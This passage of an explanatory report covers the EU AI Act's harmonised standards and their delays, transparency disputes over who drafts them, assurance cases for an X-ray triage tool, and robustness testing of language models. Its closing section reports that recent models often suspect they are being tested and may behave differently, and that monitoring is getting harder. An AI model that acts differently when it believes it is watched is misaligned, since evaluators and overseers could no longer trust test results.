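| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as the X-ray tool | Whoever the product law requires, which for the X-ray tool is a notified body | If the product law lets manufacturers avoid an outside body by applying harmonised standards, they must also apply standards covering the AI Act's requirements |

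The first row comes from Article 43(1). A biometric provider must use a notified body if it has applied only part of the relevant standards, or if no harmonised standards exist and the Commission has not issued common specifications. Common specifications are technical rules the Commission can write under Article 41 when standards are missing or inadequate. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body has to assess only the restricted part.

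Standards therefore have commercial value for a company that sells face recognition, because it can avoid the cost and delay of an outside assessment only with a full set of them. The recruitment company in the second row may assess its own software with or without standards, but the lack of a robustness standard leaves it with less guidance and no presumption of conformity.

The rule for biometric systems arguably has the wrong priorities, because a provider that follows a standard can still make mistakes, and nobody outside the company would check its tests. The usual defence is that a detailed standard leaves less to judgement. This is persuasive if the standard contains reproducible tests and clear pass marks, but much less so if providers choose their own thresholds.

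### The position in December 2026

Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the first citation came on 14 October 2026. The cited standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management for providers of high-risk systems. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

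EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers to have procedures for matters such as design control, testing, data management and incident reports. A provider could use the standard to show that it has a process for testing robustness, but not that its X-ray tool is robust. The presumption of conformity also may not cover Article 17. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 40(1) links the presumption for high-risk systems to Articles 8 to 15, and a draft request from the European Commission mentions Articles 9 to 15. A provider that relies on EN 18286 for Article 17 should therefore check which duties are named in the decision citing the standard.

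The standards closest to robustness and transparency are at earlier stages.

| Document | Subject | Article | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15 | Registered as a project in August 2026 |
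| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | 15 | Registered as a project in August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Opened for public comment in October 2026 |

JTC 21 renumbered the prEN 18229 series in 2026. Until then, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. A 2025 article that recommends "prEN 18229-2" for robustness therefore refers to work that is now in Part 5 and back at an early stage. A company should cite a draft's title and date as well as its number.

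CEN and CENELEC have already missed two deadlines. These were April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026. The Commission's current request reportedly expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after the robustness project was registered. In that time the committee would have to agree on a draft, put it through an enquiry that normally takes about three months, and deal with the comments. An extension or a new request therefore seems almost unavoidable.

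The delays also contributed to a change in the law. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, partly because the standards were late and member states were slow to set up their systems for enforcement and conformity assessment. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, entered into force on 27 July.

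High-risk systems listed in Annex III must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. These dates are fixed, so providers will have to comply even if the standards are late again.

The history of EN 18286 gives a rough idea of whether the robustness standard will arrive in time. EN 18286 went to public enquiry at the end of October 2025, and the Commission cited it almost a year later. At the same pace, a robustness standard would have to reach enquiry by about mid-December 2026 to be cited before the first deadline, and by about August 2027 for the second. A project registered in August 2026 is very unlikely to meet the earlier date. Even the later date is uncertain, because this estimate rests on one case and robustness is arguably harder to standardise than quality management.

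Providers of face recognition should therefore prepare for an assessment by a notified body in 2027. They may have trouble finding one, because the conformity assessment system is also behind schedule.

### Why ISO/IEC standards are not enough

The Commission says it prefers to rely on international standards when they fit the law, but it concluded that some of the international standards for AI did not. Adopting existing ISO/IEC standards unchanged and citing them would have been the quickest solution.

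The Commission's Joint Research Centre explained in October 2024 that international AI standards mostly treat risk as something that affects an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If the X-ray company insured itself against lawsuits over missed collapsed lungs, for example, it would reduce its own risk but not the danger to patients. The centre also wanted standards to cover AI systems themselves, not only the organisations that make them, and to be specific enough for an assessor to check.

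The Commission similarly judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, finding "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. EN 18286 exists for this reason. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse many of its procedures, but it should compare them with EN 18286 clause by clause rather than assume that being certified meets its requirements.

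The ISO/IEC documents on robustness and transparency have different problems. The taxonomy in ISO/IEC 12792 does not require a provider to disclose any particular item, while Article 13(3) of the Act requires a list of items. ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to prove properties of neural networks, but the Act also applies to systems that use other techniques. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 is also limited to neural networks. It lets developers set their own thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with a checklist that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

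European drafters will have trouble with thresholds too, because their robustness standard must suit both X-ray tools and recruitment software. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft harmonised standards, and one of their main concerns was how detailed the technical requirements were.

Until the Commission cites a robustness standard, the ISO/IEC documents can still serve as evidence. Providers have to prepare technical documentation, and Annex IV sets out its contents. If a provider has not applied harmonised standards, it must describe in detail how it meets the requirements and list the other standards it has used. The X-ray company could write:

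> No harmonised standard on robustness was available. We assessed robustness under Article 15(4) with the statistical methods in the December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3. We set the thresholds before testing, and annex 6 explains how we derived them from the clinical risks. Annex 7 contains the results for each type of X-ray machine.

Following ISO/IEC 24029 does not by itself show that a tool complies with the AI Act, because the series is not cited in the Official Journal of the EU and covers only part of what the Act requires. Following the series gives an assessor something to examine, but the company must still show that its method was good enough.

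The Commission has other options if the standards remain late. In February 2026, it was not planning to write common specifications but said it could publish guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help a provider understand the Act but would not create a presumption of conformity. The same is true of the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for those models.

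### Speeding up the standards

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports two decisions that the CEN and CENELEC Technical Board made in response to the missed deadlines, to help JTC 21. On 30 September 2025 the board postponed proposals for new projects so that the committee could concentrate on the standards for the Act. In October it shortened the procedure for the delayed drafts. It allowed standards that win the enquiry vote to be published without the formal vote, and small groups of experts to finish the drafts that were furthest behind.

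Skipping the formal vote saves months, and it does little harm if the text hardly changes after the enquiry. It is riskier when a draft attracts hundreds of comments and the experts rewrite important clauses, because national bodies never vote on the rewritten text. The Commission's assessment only partly replaces that vote, because the Commission mainly checks whether the standard fits the law, and a robustness test can fit the wording of Article 15 and still be a poor test.

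Small drafting groups involve a similar compromise. They can agree on text faster than large groups, but organisations with few staff are less likely to have a place in them.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to speed up European standard-setting in general. It aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications and let companies use interim results to support their claims of conformity. It would also replace the regulation that now governs the whole process (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it, so it may come too late for the first set of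 AI standards.

### Who writes the standards, and who can watch?

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman. It argued that large technology companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public could not see who sat on the committee, whom they worked for or what they said. It wanted the Commission to require publication of experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents.

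The campaigners had already raised this with the European Commission, which replied in January 2025 that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC wrote or how they wrote it, and could only decide whether to endorse a finished standard. The Ombudsman asked how this fitted with James Elliott Construction, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor their development. In its 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it has a "central role" before, during and after drafting, but maintained that the technical content is up to the standards bodies.

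In a second case, Public.Resource.Org, the Court ruled in 2024 that the public interest can require the Commission to disclose harmonised standards. The Commission takes the ruling to apply only after a standard is cited, when it has legal effects. By that reasoning, the public should now be able to obtain EN 18286 from the Commission, but not drafts of the robustness standard or minutes of the meetings about them. The Commission added that releasing such papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

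Under this reading, people get access to the rules only once they can no longer influence them. The Commission and the standards bodies answer that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. This is a real opportunity, but commenters see only the draft. If a company persuaded the committee to drop a test on images from portable machines, a patients' group reading the draft might never learn that someone had proposed it.

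CEN and CENELEC replied separately that, under their rules, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in their work. They added that they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, through a dedicated website, a LinkedIn group and the ETUC newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

According to a March 2025 questionnaire cited by the Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. This weakens the claim that industry has a majority, but it does not show who has the most influence, such as who writes the drafts or attends every meeting. An "independent" could also be a consultant with clients in the industry. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list there gives only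 the national body that appointed each expert.

Money also affects who can take part. The EU gives consumer, environmental, trade union and small business organisations annual grants for standardisation. On average, the consumer organisation ANEC receives €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, which must cover all their standards work, not only AI. Even so, Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness.

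The Commission refused to apply its own rules for expert groups to JTC 21. Those rules require experts to have no conflict of interest, so they would exclude people who work for AI providers, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. That is a good reason to keep these experts but a weak reason to withhold the names of their employers, since publishing the names would let readers judge possible bias and the committee would lose little expertise. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

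In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman called these unresolved issues significant. The Ombudsman noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.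 Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own rules. The Commission has some leverage because it writes the requests and pays for part of the work. If it has to renew its request in early 2027, it could ask them to publish affiliations and minutes as part of the new terms.

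## How can tests and documents be combined into an assurance case?

Until the Commission cites a robustness standard, the X-ray company must itself persuade assessors that its triage tool is robust enough. It may have a test report, a description of its training data, logs and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If it gives a hospital only these documents, the hospital still has to work out which claim each one supports and what is missing. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and states the assumptions. Engineers have long used such cases in aviation, rail, defence and nuclear power, usually calling them "safety cases".

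### Claim, argument, evidence and assumptions

The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 (*Systems and software engineering*, 2022), divides an assurance case into three fields: a claim with its supporting argument, a set of evidence items, and an introduction for the reader. The argument is a chain of inferences, each deriving a claim from other claims, that ends in evidence.

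Each item of evidence has four parts: the document or data, the scope in which it applies, its uncertainty, and the assumptions behind it. For a test report on the X-ray tool, the scope might be version 3.1 on three models of X-ray machine, and the uncertainty might be a margin of 3 percentage points. One assumption would be that radiologists labelled the test images correctly.

The standard sets requirements for the structure and terminology of an assurance case, but not for the quality of its contents. A company could therefore comply fully and still present a well-organised argument for a false conclusion.

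By definition, the argument has to be sound, which in logic means that its premises are true and guarantee the conclusion. Few arguments about AI are sound in this sense. If the tool finds 360 of 400 collapsed lungs, it will probably find about 90% of the next 400, but this isn't guaranteed. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter assurance cases, describes such inductive steps as common and recommends deductive ones instead. To make this step deductive, the company would have to add the missing premise, for example that next year's patients and machines will resemble those in the test. That premise is still uncertain, but stating it separately lets a reviewer challenge it.

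### Drawing the argument

Users of 15026-2 can choose their own notation. A common one is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses for its own cases. GSN shows the argument as a tree. Rectangles contain the claims, or "goals". A parallelogram below a claim gives the strategy for breaking it into smaller ones, and circles at the bottom contain the evidence. Rounded rectangles give context, such as a list of the hospital's X-ray machines, and ovals contain assumptions and justifications.

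A diamond under a goal means that the goal still needs support. This may be the most useful symbol, because such a gap is easy to miss in a long report. *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* similarly recommends GSN because arguments in free text are often hard to follow.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes between rebutting and undercutting defeaters.

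A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. The company claims that its tool marks 91% of collapsed lungs as urgent (its sensitivity), so the hospital's own result of 38 out of 50, or 76%, is a rebutting defeater.

An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. If the company had tested only on unusually large collapsed lungs, the claim could still be true, but the test would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

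A developer can respond to a defeater with new evidence, with a narrower claim, or by admitting that some doubt remains.

### A case for the X-ray tool

Suppose a hospital uses three models of X-ray machine, one of them portable. The company makes this top claim:

> On each of the three models, version 3.1's sensitivity for collapsed lungs is no more than 5 percentage points below the stated 91%.

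The tool therefore has to find at least 86% of collapsed lungs on every model. Five sub-claims support the top claim.

| Sub-claim | Supporting evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The company identified the differences between machines that matter | A survey of the models, software versions and settings in use | The survey left out the software that processes the images |
| The test data represent these differences | A count of test images for each model and setting, with their sources | The images came from the same models at other hospitals, which use other settings |
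| The results meet the threshold | A test report with a confidence interval for each model | A good overall result hides a failure on one model |
| The installed tool matches the tested one | The model's digital fingerprint, a record of the settings, and a repeat test on the hospital's equipment | Somebody changed the cut-off score after the test |
| Monitoring will catch drift, a change in the inputs or in performance over time | Logs, and a monthly comparison with the radiologists' reports | The hospital sees too few collapsed lungs to notice a decline quickly |

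Recent studies of breast screening suggest that these defeaters are realistic. Mammograms differ from chest X-rays, but the software for both has to process images from the same variety of machines.

Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, collected settings from 498 systems in the UK. They found seven models, each with two to seven versions of the workstation software. They also cite a case in which an AI program began to recall about four times as many women after a software upgrade changed the images barely visibly. A survey that listed only model names would miss such a change.

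The X-ray company could respond by reading the settings from the data that each machine stores with its images, as Mackenzie and colleagues did. But three machine models, each with four software versions and three processing settings, would make 36 combinations. With 400 images of collapsed lungs for each combination, the company would need 14,400 images, so it will have to group similar settings and justify the groups.

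The case also depends on other companies. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that manufacturers build their cases on those of their suppliers and link them through assumptions. For instance, the X-ray company could assume that a machine's image processing stays the same, and the machine's manufacturer would have to support that assumption in its own case.

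An overall result can hide a serious failure. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI program on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. With one cut-off for all machines, the program flagged 83.8% of cancers overall, but 90.5% on the Siemens and GE models and only 65.7% on the Philips model. A separate cut-off for the Philips model raised the share flagged there to 77.1%. Only 35 of the cancers were on Philips images, so both Philips figures are imprecise.

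An executive at the supplier said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but no detailed description of the images was public. Before buying, a hospital with Philips machines would have wanted to know which machines the images came from.

The X-ray company's published result, 273 of 300 collapsed lungs found, has the same weakness, because the detection rate could still be much lower on portable machines. *Assurance 2.0* calls for evidence that distinguishes a claim from its opposite, which this result fails to do. Suppose the company tests the tool on 400 collapsed lungs from each model of X-ray machine, and it finds 368, 364 and 360. The lowest result is 90%, with a confidence interval from about 87% to 93%, so all three models meet the threshold.

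A matching fingerprint does not show that the cut-off score is unchanged. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of Google's mammography AI in London, in which the AI did not influence care. The researchers had set the cut-off with images from 2016. In 2023 the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at another, more than twice as many as the first human reader. After about two weeks the researchers adjusted the cut-off, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The adjustment was sensible, but a sensitivity measured at one cut-off does not apply at another. If the hospital changes the X-ray tool's cut-off, the company has to provide new evidence for the sub-claim about results.

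Monitoring is probably the weakest step. Suppose the hospital sees 20 collapsed lungs a month and investigates whenever the tool misses five or more. If sensitivity fell to 76%, about 54% of months would trigger an investigation, so staff would usually notice within two or three months. If it fell to 85%, just below the promised level, only 17% of months would trigger one, and the problem could easily go unnoticed for half a year. A lower trigger would catch it sooner but cause more false alarms. Kelly and colleagues had a similar difficulty because their figures varied considerably from week to week.

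Small doubts also add up. If each of the five sub-claims is 95% likely to be true and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 77%.

### Which steps do the standards support?

The standards help with all five sub-claims, but not with the question of whether the threshold is safe enough.

| Question | Robustness (draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3) | Transparency and logging |
|---|---|---|
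| Which differences matter? | Requires a record of the intended domain and recommends describing the perturbations | ISO/IEC 12792 has an entry for expected inputs |
| Do the test data represent them? | Requires the developer to document and justify how it obtained the data | ISO/IEC 12792 has entries for provenance and biases |
| Do the results meet the threshold? | Provides measures and a rule for passing | ISO/IEC 12792 helps to report the results but not to test them |
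| Is it the same tool? | Covers changes in arithmetic on new hardware | ISO/IEC 12792 defines the digital fingerprint |
| Will monitoring catch drift? | Requires regular tests with the same thresholds | prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970 cover logs |
| Is the threshold safe enough? | Requires a justification but gives no values | No support |

With 240 collapsed lungs a year, a sensitivity of 91% leaves about 22 patients in the ordinary queue, and 86% leaves about 34. The extra 12 patients may come to no harm if radiologists clear that queue within an hour, but some could die if it takes two days. The hospital therefore needs its own waiting times, medical evidence on delays, and a comparison with its results before it had the tool. Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk then has to do so. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, recommends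 safety cases partly because writing one makes such judgements explicit.

A safety case also has to cover what people do with the tool's output. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* points out that arguments about the AI alone do not fully address this. A radiologist who trusts the label "not urgent" might examine the image less carefully, and a test of the tool's sensitivity would not detect that.

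### The AMLAS method

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Define the component's role and the safety requirements it has to meet.
2. Translate these into measurable requirements for the model.
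3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify the model with data that the developers have not seen.
6. Install the model, test it in the whole system and monitor it.

Each stage has a GSN template with blanks for the developer to fill in. In a cancer-screening example, the second stage produces rates of true and false positives that take account of how well human experts perform and how closely they check the output. The third stage could require images that represent the types of X-ray machine in UK hospitals. If the model fails verification, the developer returns to an earlier stage.

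AMLAS also leaves open how much risk is acceptable. That level is an input to the method, and its first template includes an explicit assumption that the safety requirements are correct. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving acceptance criteria from the performance of an existing system, from safety standards, or from the views of experts and users.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician. This experimental program recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. They defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with low blood pressure. In records containing 984,269 decision points, doctors made such decisions 21,489 times, and the program would have made 20,079. After they retrained the program with a penalty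 for these decisions, the number fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' figure.

These figures are modest evidence of safety, because they come from the training data and count the same decisions that the retraining targeted. Medicine has no agreed limit for low blood pressure, so the researchers repeated the original comparison with a range of limits. Other doctors can see the four definitions and dispute them, which may be the more lasting benefit.

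*Ergo, SMIRK is safe* presents an independent AMLAS safety case for a component that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brakes, and notes that the process yields 34 pieces of evidence. Paterson and colleagues describe applying AMLAS to a wildfire alert system and a prostate cancer tool. Clinical use of the cancer tool revealed a hazard its designers had not foreseen. The tool could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to revisit the original hazard analysis.

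These applications show that teams in different fields can follow AMLAS. To find out whether it makes systems safer, researchers would have to compare similar systems built with and without it. AMLAS focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it for systems that learn by trial and error.

### Judgement in the emotion-recognition study

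Assessors can also organise evidence using the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, which covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They collect evidence for each criterion and use it to argue that the system meets the requirements, much as in an assurance case. Autischer and colleagues applied the reliability and fairness parts to the emotion-recognition system from the art installation, which classifies faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise.

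| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in its answers | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The original network's accuracy looked tolerable, but testing revealed that the network assigned nearly equal probabilities to the four emotions. The documents had not revealed this problem. Exactly equal probabilities would give a confidence of 25% and an entropy of 1.39.

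The improved version passed, although some of the evidence has defeaters. The two accuracy figures come from different collections of images, so easier photographs may explain part of the gain. If 78.7% is the average confidence across all answers, the new network is overconfident, because it is right only 68.2% of the time, yet Autischer and colleagues treat the higher confidence as an improvement. They also used software to label people's race, age and gender. If the software makes more mistakes with some groups, the fairness results are unreliable.

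Other parts of the assessment depended on judgement. The minimum accuracy was 60%, which may be acceptable when a mistake only changes the plot of a film. The assessors accepted a gap of 7.85 percentage points between racial groups. They also accepted 45.6% accuracy for people aged 70 or over, because they could not find more training images and older people were not the main audience. They add that other uses would require solving this problem before certification. An assurance case would record each of these decisions as a claim with a justification, but it would not make the decisions easier.

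### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, and the definition in 15026-2 requires a "convincing" argument. They may look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against their claim. *CoDefeater* (2024) warns about this bias and cites the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military plane. A fire destroyed the plane over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious fire hazards.

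One accident cannot show how common the bias is, or whether a different kind of safety document would have prevented it. But AI companies have the same incentives, because they may want to release a product on a fixed date.

15026-2 recommends presenting as much uncertainty as possible to counter unconscious bias. Searching for defeaters is a more active remedy, but the people searching can be biased too. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process the search can become superficial and depend on each reviewer's expertise. It proposes a classification of defeaters to guide reviewers. *CoDefeater* explores whether language models can suggest defeaters that people have missed, though someone would still have to judge which suggestions matter.

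A company can also fill its case with trivial doubts that are easy to answer, or adjust a numerical confidence score until it looks good. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about both and recommends a written record for each defeater, including its severity, the reasons for raising or dismissing it, and the assumptions behind them. The X-ray company might write:

> **Doubt:** Our test images from portable machines came from other hospitals, where the image processing may differ.
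>
> **Severity:** High, because many patients who need a portable machine are too ill to move.
>
> **Assumption:** This hospital uses the same processing version as the test hospitals.
>
> **Status:** Open until the hospital confirms its version.

The record is useful only if someone is willing to write entries that could delay the product. The company could give this job to a team that did not build the tool and reward that team for finding serious defeaters. The hospital could also ask its own radiologists and medical physicists to add entries before it signs the contract.

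## Do these methods work for language models and AI agents?

The X-ray tool has one task and gives each image a score. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, accepts almost any text, and often images, and replies in text of any length. An AI agent is a program in which such a model chooses actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, often over many steps. Language models are neural networks, so the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 formally applies to them, but several of its assumptions don't fit them well.

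### Assumptions that weaken

Suppose a railway operator uses an agent to read inspectors' notes and book repairs. A robustness claim about this agent is easier to define than one about the underlying model. Under the draft, the developer starts by defining the intended domain. The company that trained the model cannot do this usefully, because its customers also use the model to write poems and check contracts. The railway operator can limit the domain to notes from its own inspectors about its own track, although inspectors can still type anything into a note.

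The stability formula, f(x′) = f(x), makes sense when the output is "crack" or "no crack". A language model may answer "Repair this by Friday" one time and "This needs fixing within the week" the next, and the tester has to decide whether the two mean the same thing. Testers often use a second language model for this, but it also makes mistakes. Actions can be easier to compare than text, because a tester can check whether the agent booked the right repair for the right date.

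The formula also assumes that f(x) has a single value. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same note can lead to different bookings. Testers can hold the random choices constant, but Bisconti and Galisai point out that such tests often don't reflect real operation, which involves many servers, changing loads and model updates. They want standards to define reproducibility as stable measurements instead of identical outputs. Two laboratories would then agree if both found that the agent booked the right repair in about 96% of runs, even if it failed on different runs.

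Text also has no good equivalent of "2 grey levels". Changing one letter turns "the crack is now growing" into "the crack is not growing", and an agent that treated both notes alike would be wrong. Yet a complete rewrite can keep the same meaning. Nobody has a formula for the set of all notes with the same meaning, so most mathematical proofs can't be done. Size is another obstacle, because large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than the networks in the verification competition.

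Providers also replace their models often. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash during question writing but could not include it in the results a few months later, because Google had withdrawn it and was sending requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash instead. If this happened to a railway operator that uses a model to read its notes, the operator's test report would cover only the old model.

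### What carries over

Targeted tests are easy to apply to language models, because the draft's example, CheckList, was developed for language software. The railway operator could use the same method on reworded notes.

Testers can also measure failure rates for language models. Repeated runs on one note, like noisy copies of a single photograph, provide little information about how the model handles other notes. The tester therefore needs many different notes to cover the domain and several runs of each to measure how much the answers vary.

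The draft's requirement to repeat earlier tests after a change suits language models well. The operator could keep 500 old notes for which it knows the correct booking, and rerun them whenever the provider changes the model. The operator's contract should require the provider to announce such changes, or the operator may not know when to test.

Agents need tests of whole tasks, because small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task only 82% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and the agent never corrects them. Asking the model what it would do is a poor substitute, because an agent performing a task receives different inputs from those in a questionnaire and can take actions that the questionnaire does not offer.

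### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested how consistently models handle tasks that people find easy. Their exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but keep the same kind of task. More than half of the questions include an image. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

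The team chose original questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. Four people then answered each question without tools, and the team kept it only if at least three were right. A further check removed 115 of the remaining 251 families for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. This matters for anyone who plans to generate rewordings automatically, because nearly half of these carefully written families failed review.

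Eighteen models then tried every question six times. The researchers used the results to estimate how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right at least once, or all 16 times, if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times.

| Model | Single try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
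| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 tries had to be right.

The strictest measure reacts sharply to a single mistake. If a model answers a question correctly in c of its six tries, the chance that four tries picked from those six are all correct is

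> C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things from n. One mistake in six gives 5/15, or a third. The score for a family is the product of its four questions, so a family with 23 correct answers out of 24 scores 96% on the single-try measure and 33% on the strictest one.

Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that Claude Opus 5.5 can solve 99% of the families, that it answers 91% of the questions correctly, or that it gets 63% of the families right every time. With a threshold of 90%, it would pass on the first two measures and fail on the third. The right measure depends on the use. The first, "at least one of 16", suits a task where a person or program can recognise a correct answer and discard the rest. If the railway agent books repairs without anybody checking, the operator needs the third measure.

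The performance drop, the simplest pass-or-fail measure in the ISO draft, would miss most of the problem. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on all four tries for 95.6% of the original questions and 93.2% of the variants. This drop of 2.4 percentage points would pass a 5-point limit, but the model got every version right every time in only 80.5% of the families. An average over all variants hides the failures because they are spread across many families. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the 89 wrong tries even though reviewers had found nothing wrong with it.

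Repeating a question and rewording it reveal different faults. GPT-6.2 Astra gets all 16 tries right in 92% of families, but if its mistakes were spread at random, it would do so in only about 70%. Its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time, so a tester would find them by trying new questions rather than repeating old ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much less predictable, and four tries would produce a mixture of right and wrong answers on about 31% of the questions.

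Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model does before answering, which users can adjust on many models. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the strictest measure falls from 92.4% at a very high setting to 74.3% at a low one. More reasoning helped much more with symbols and text than with pictures. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised the score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on vision tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers. The scoring rule had a smaller effect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries, and counting its refusals and other missing answers as correct would have raised its score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

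The exam is good evidence that a single-try score can hide inconsistency, but much weaker evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use, because the team looked for questions that cause errors. It also does not show that people are more consistent. The people who tried the original questions were right 90.8% of the time, but nobody asked them to answer all four versions four times each. A Google model graded the answers, which could favour Google's models, although OpenAI's models ranked first and second. The exam covers single replies without tools, so it does not measure how agents perform.

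### When a model can tell a test from real use

A test supports a claim about how a system behaves in use only if the system behaves the same way in the test. For the crack-finding software, an assessor mainly has to check whether the test photographs resemble those from the track. A language model may behave differently even when the test task closely matches real use, because its behaviour can also depend on signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company name.

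The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. Recent models often suspect they are in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening.

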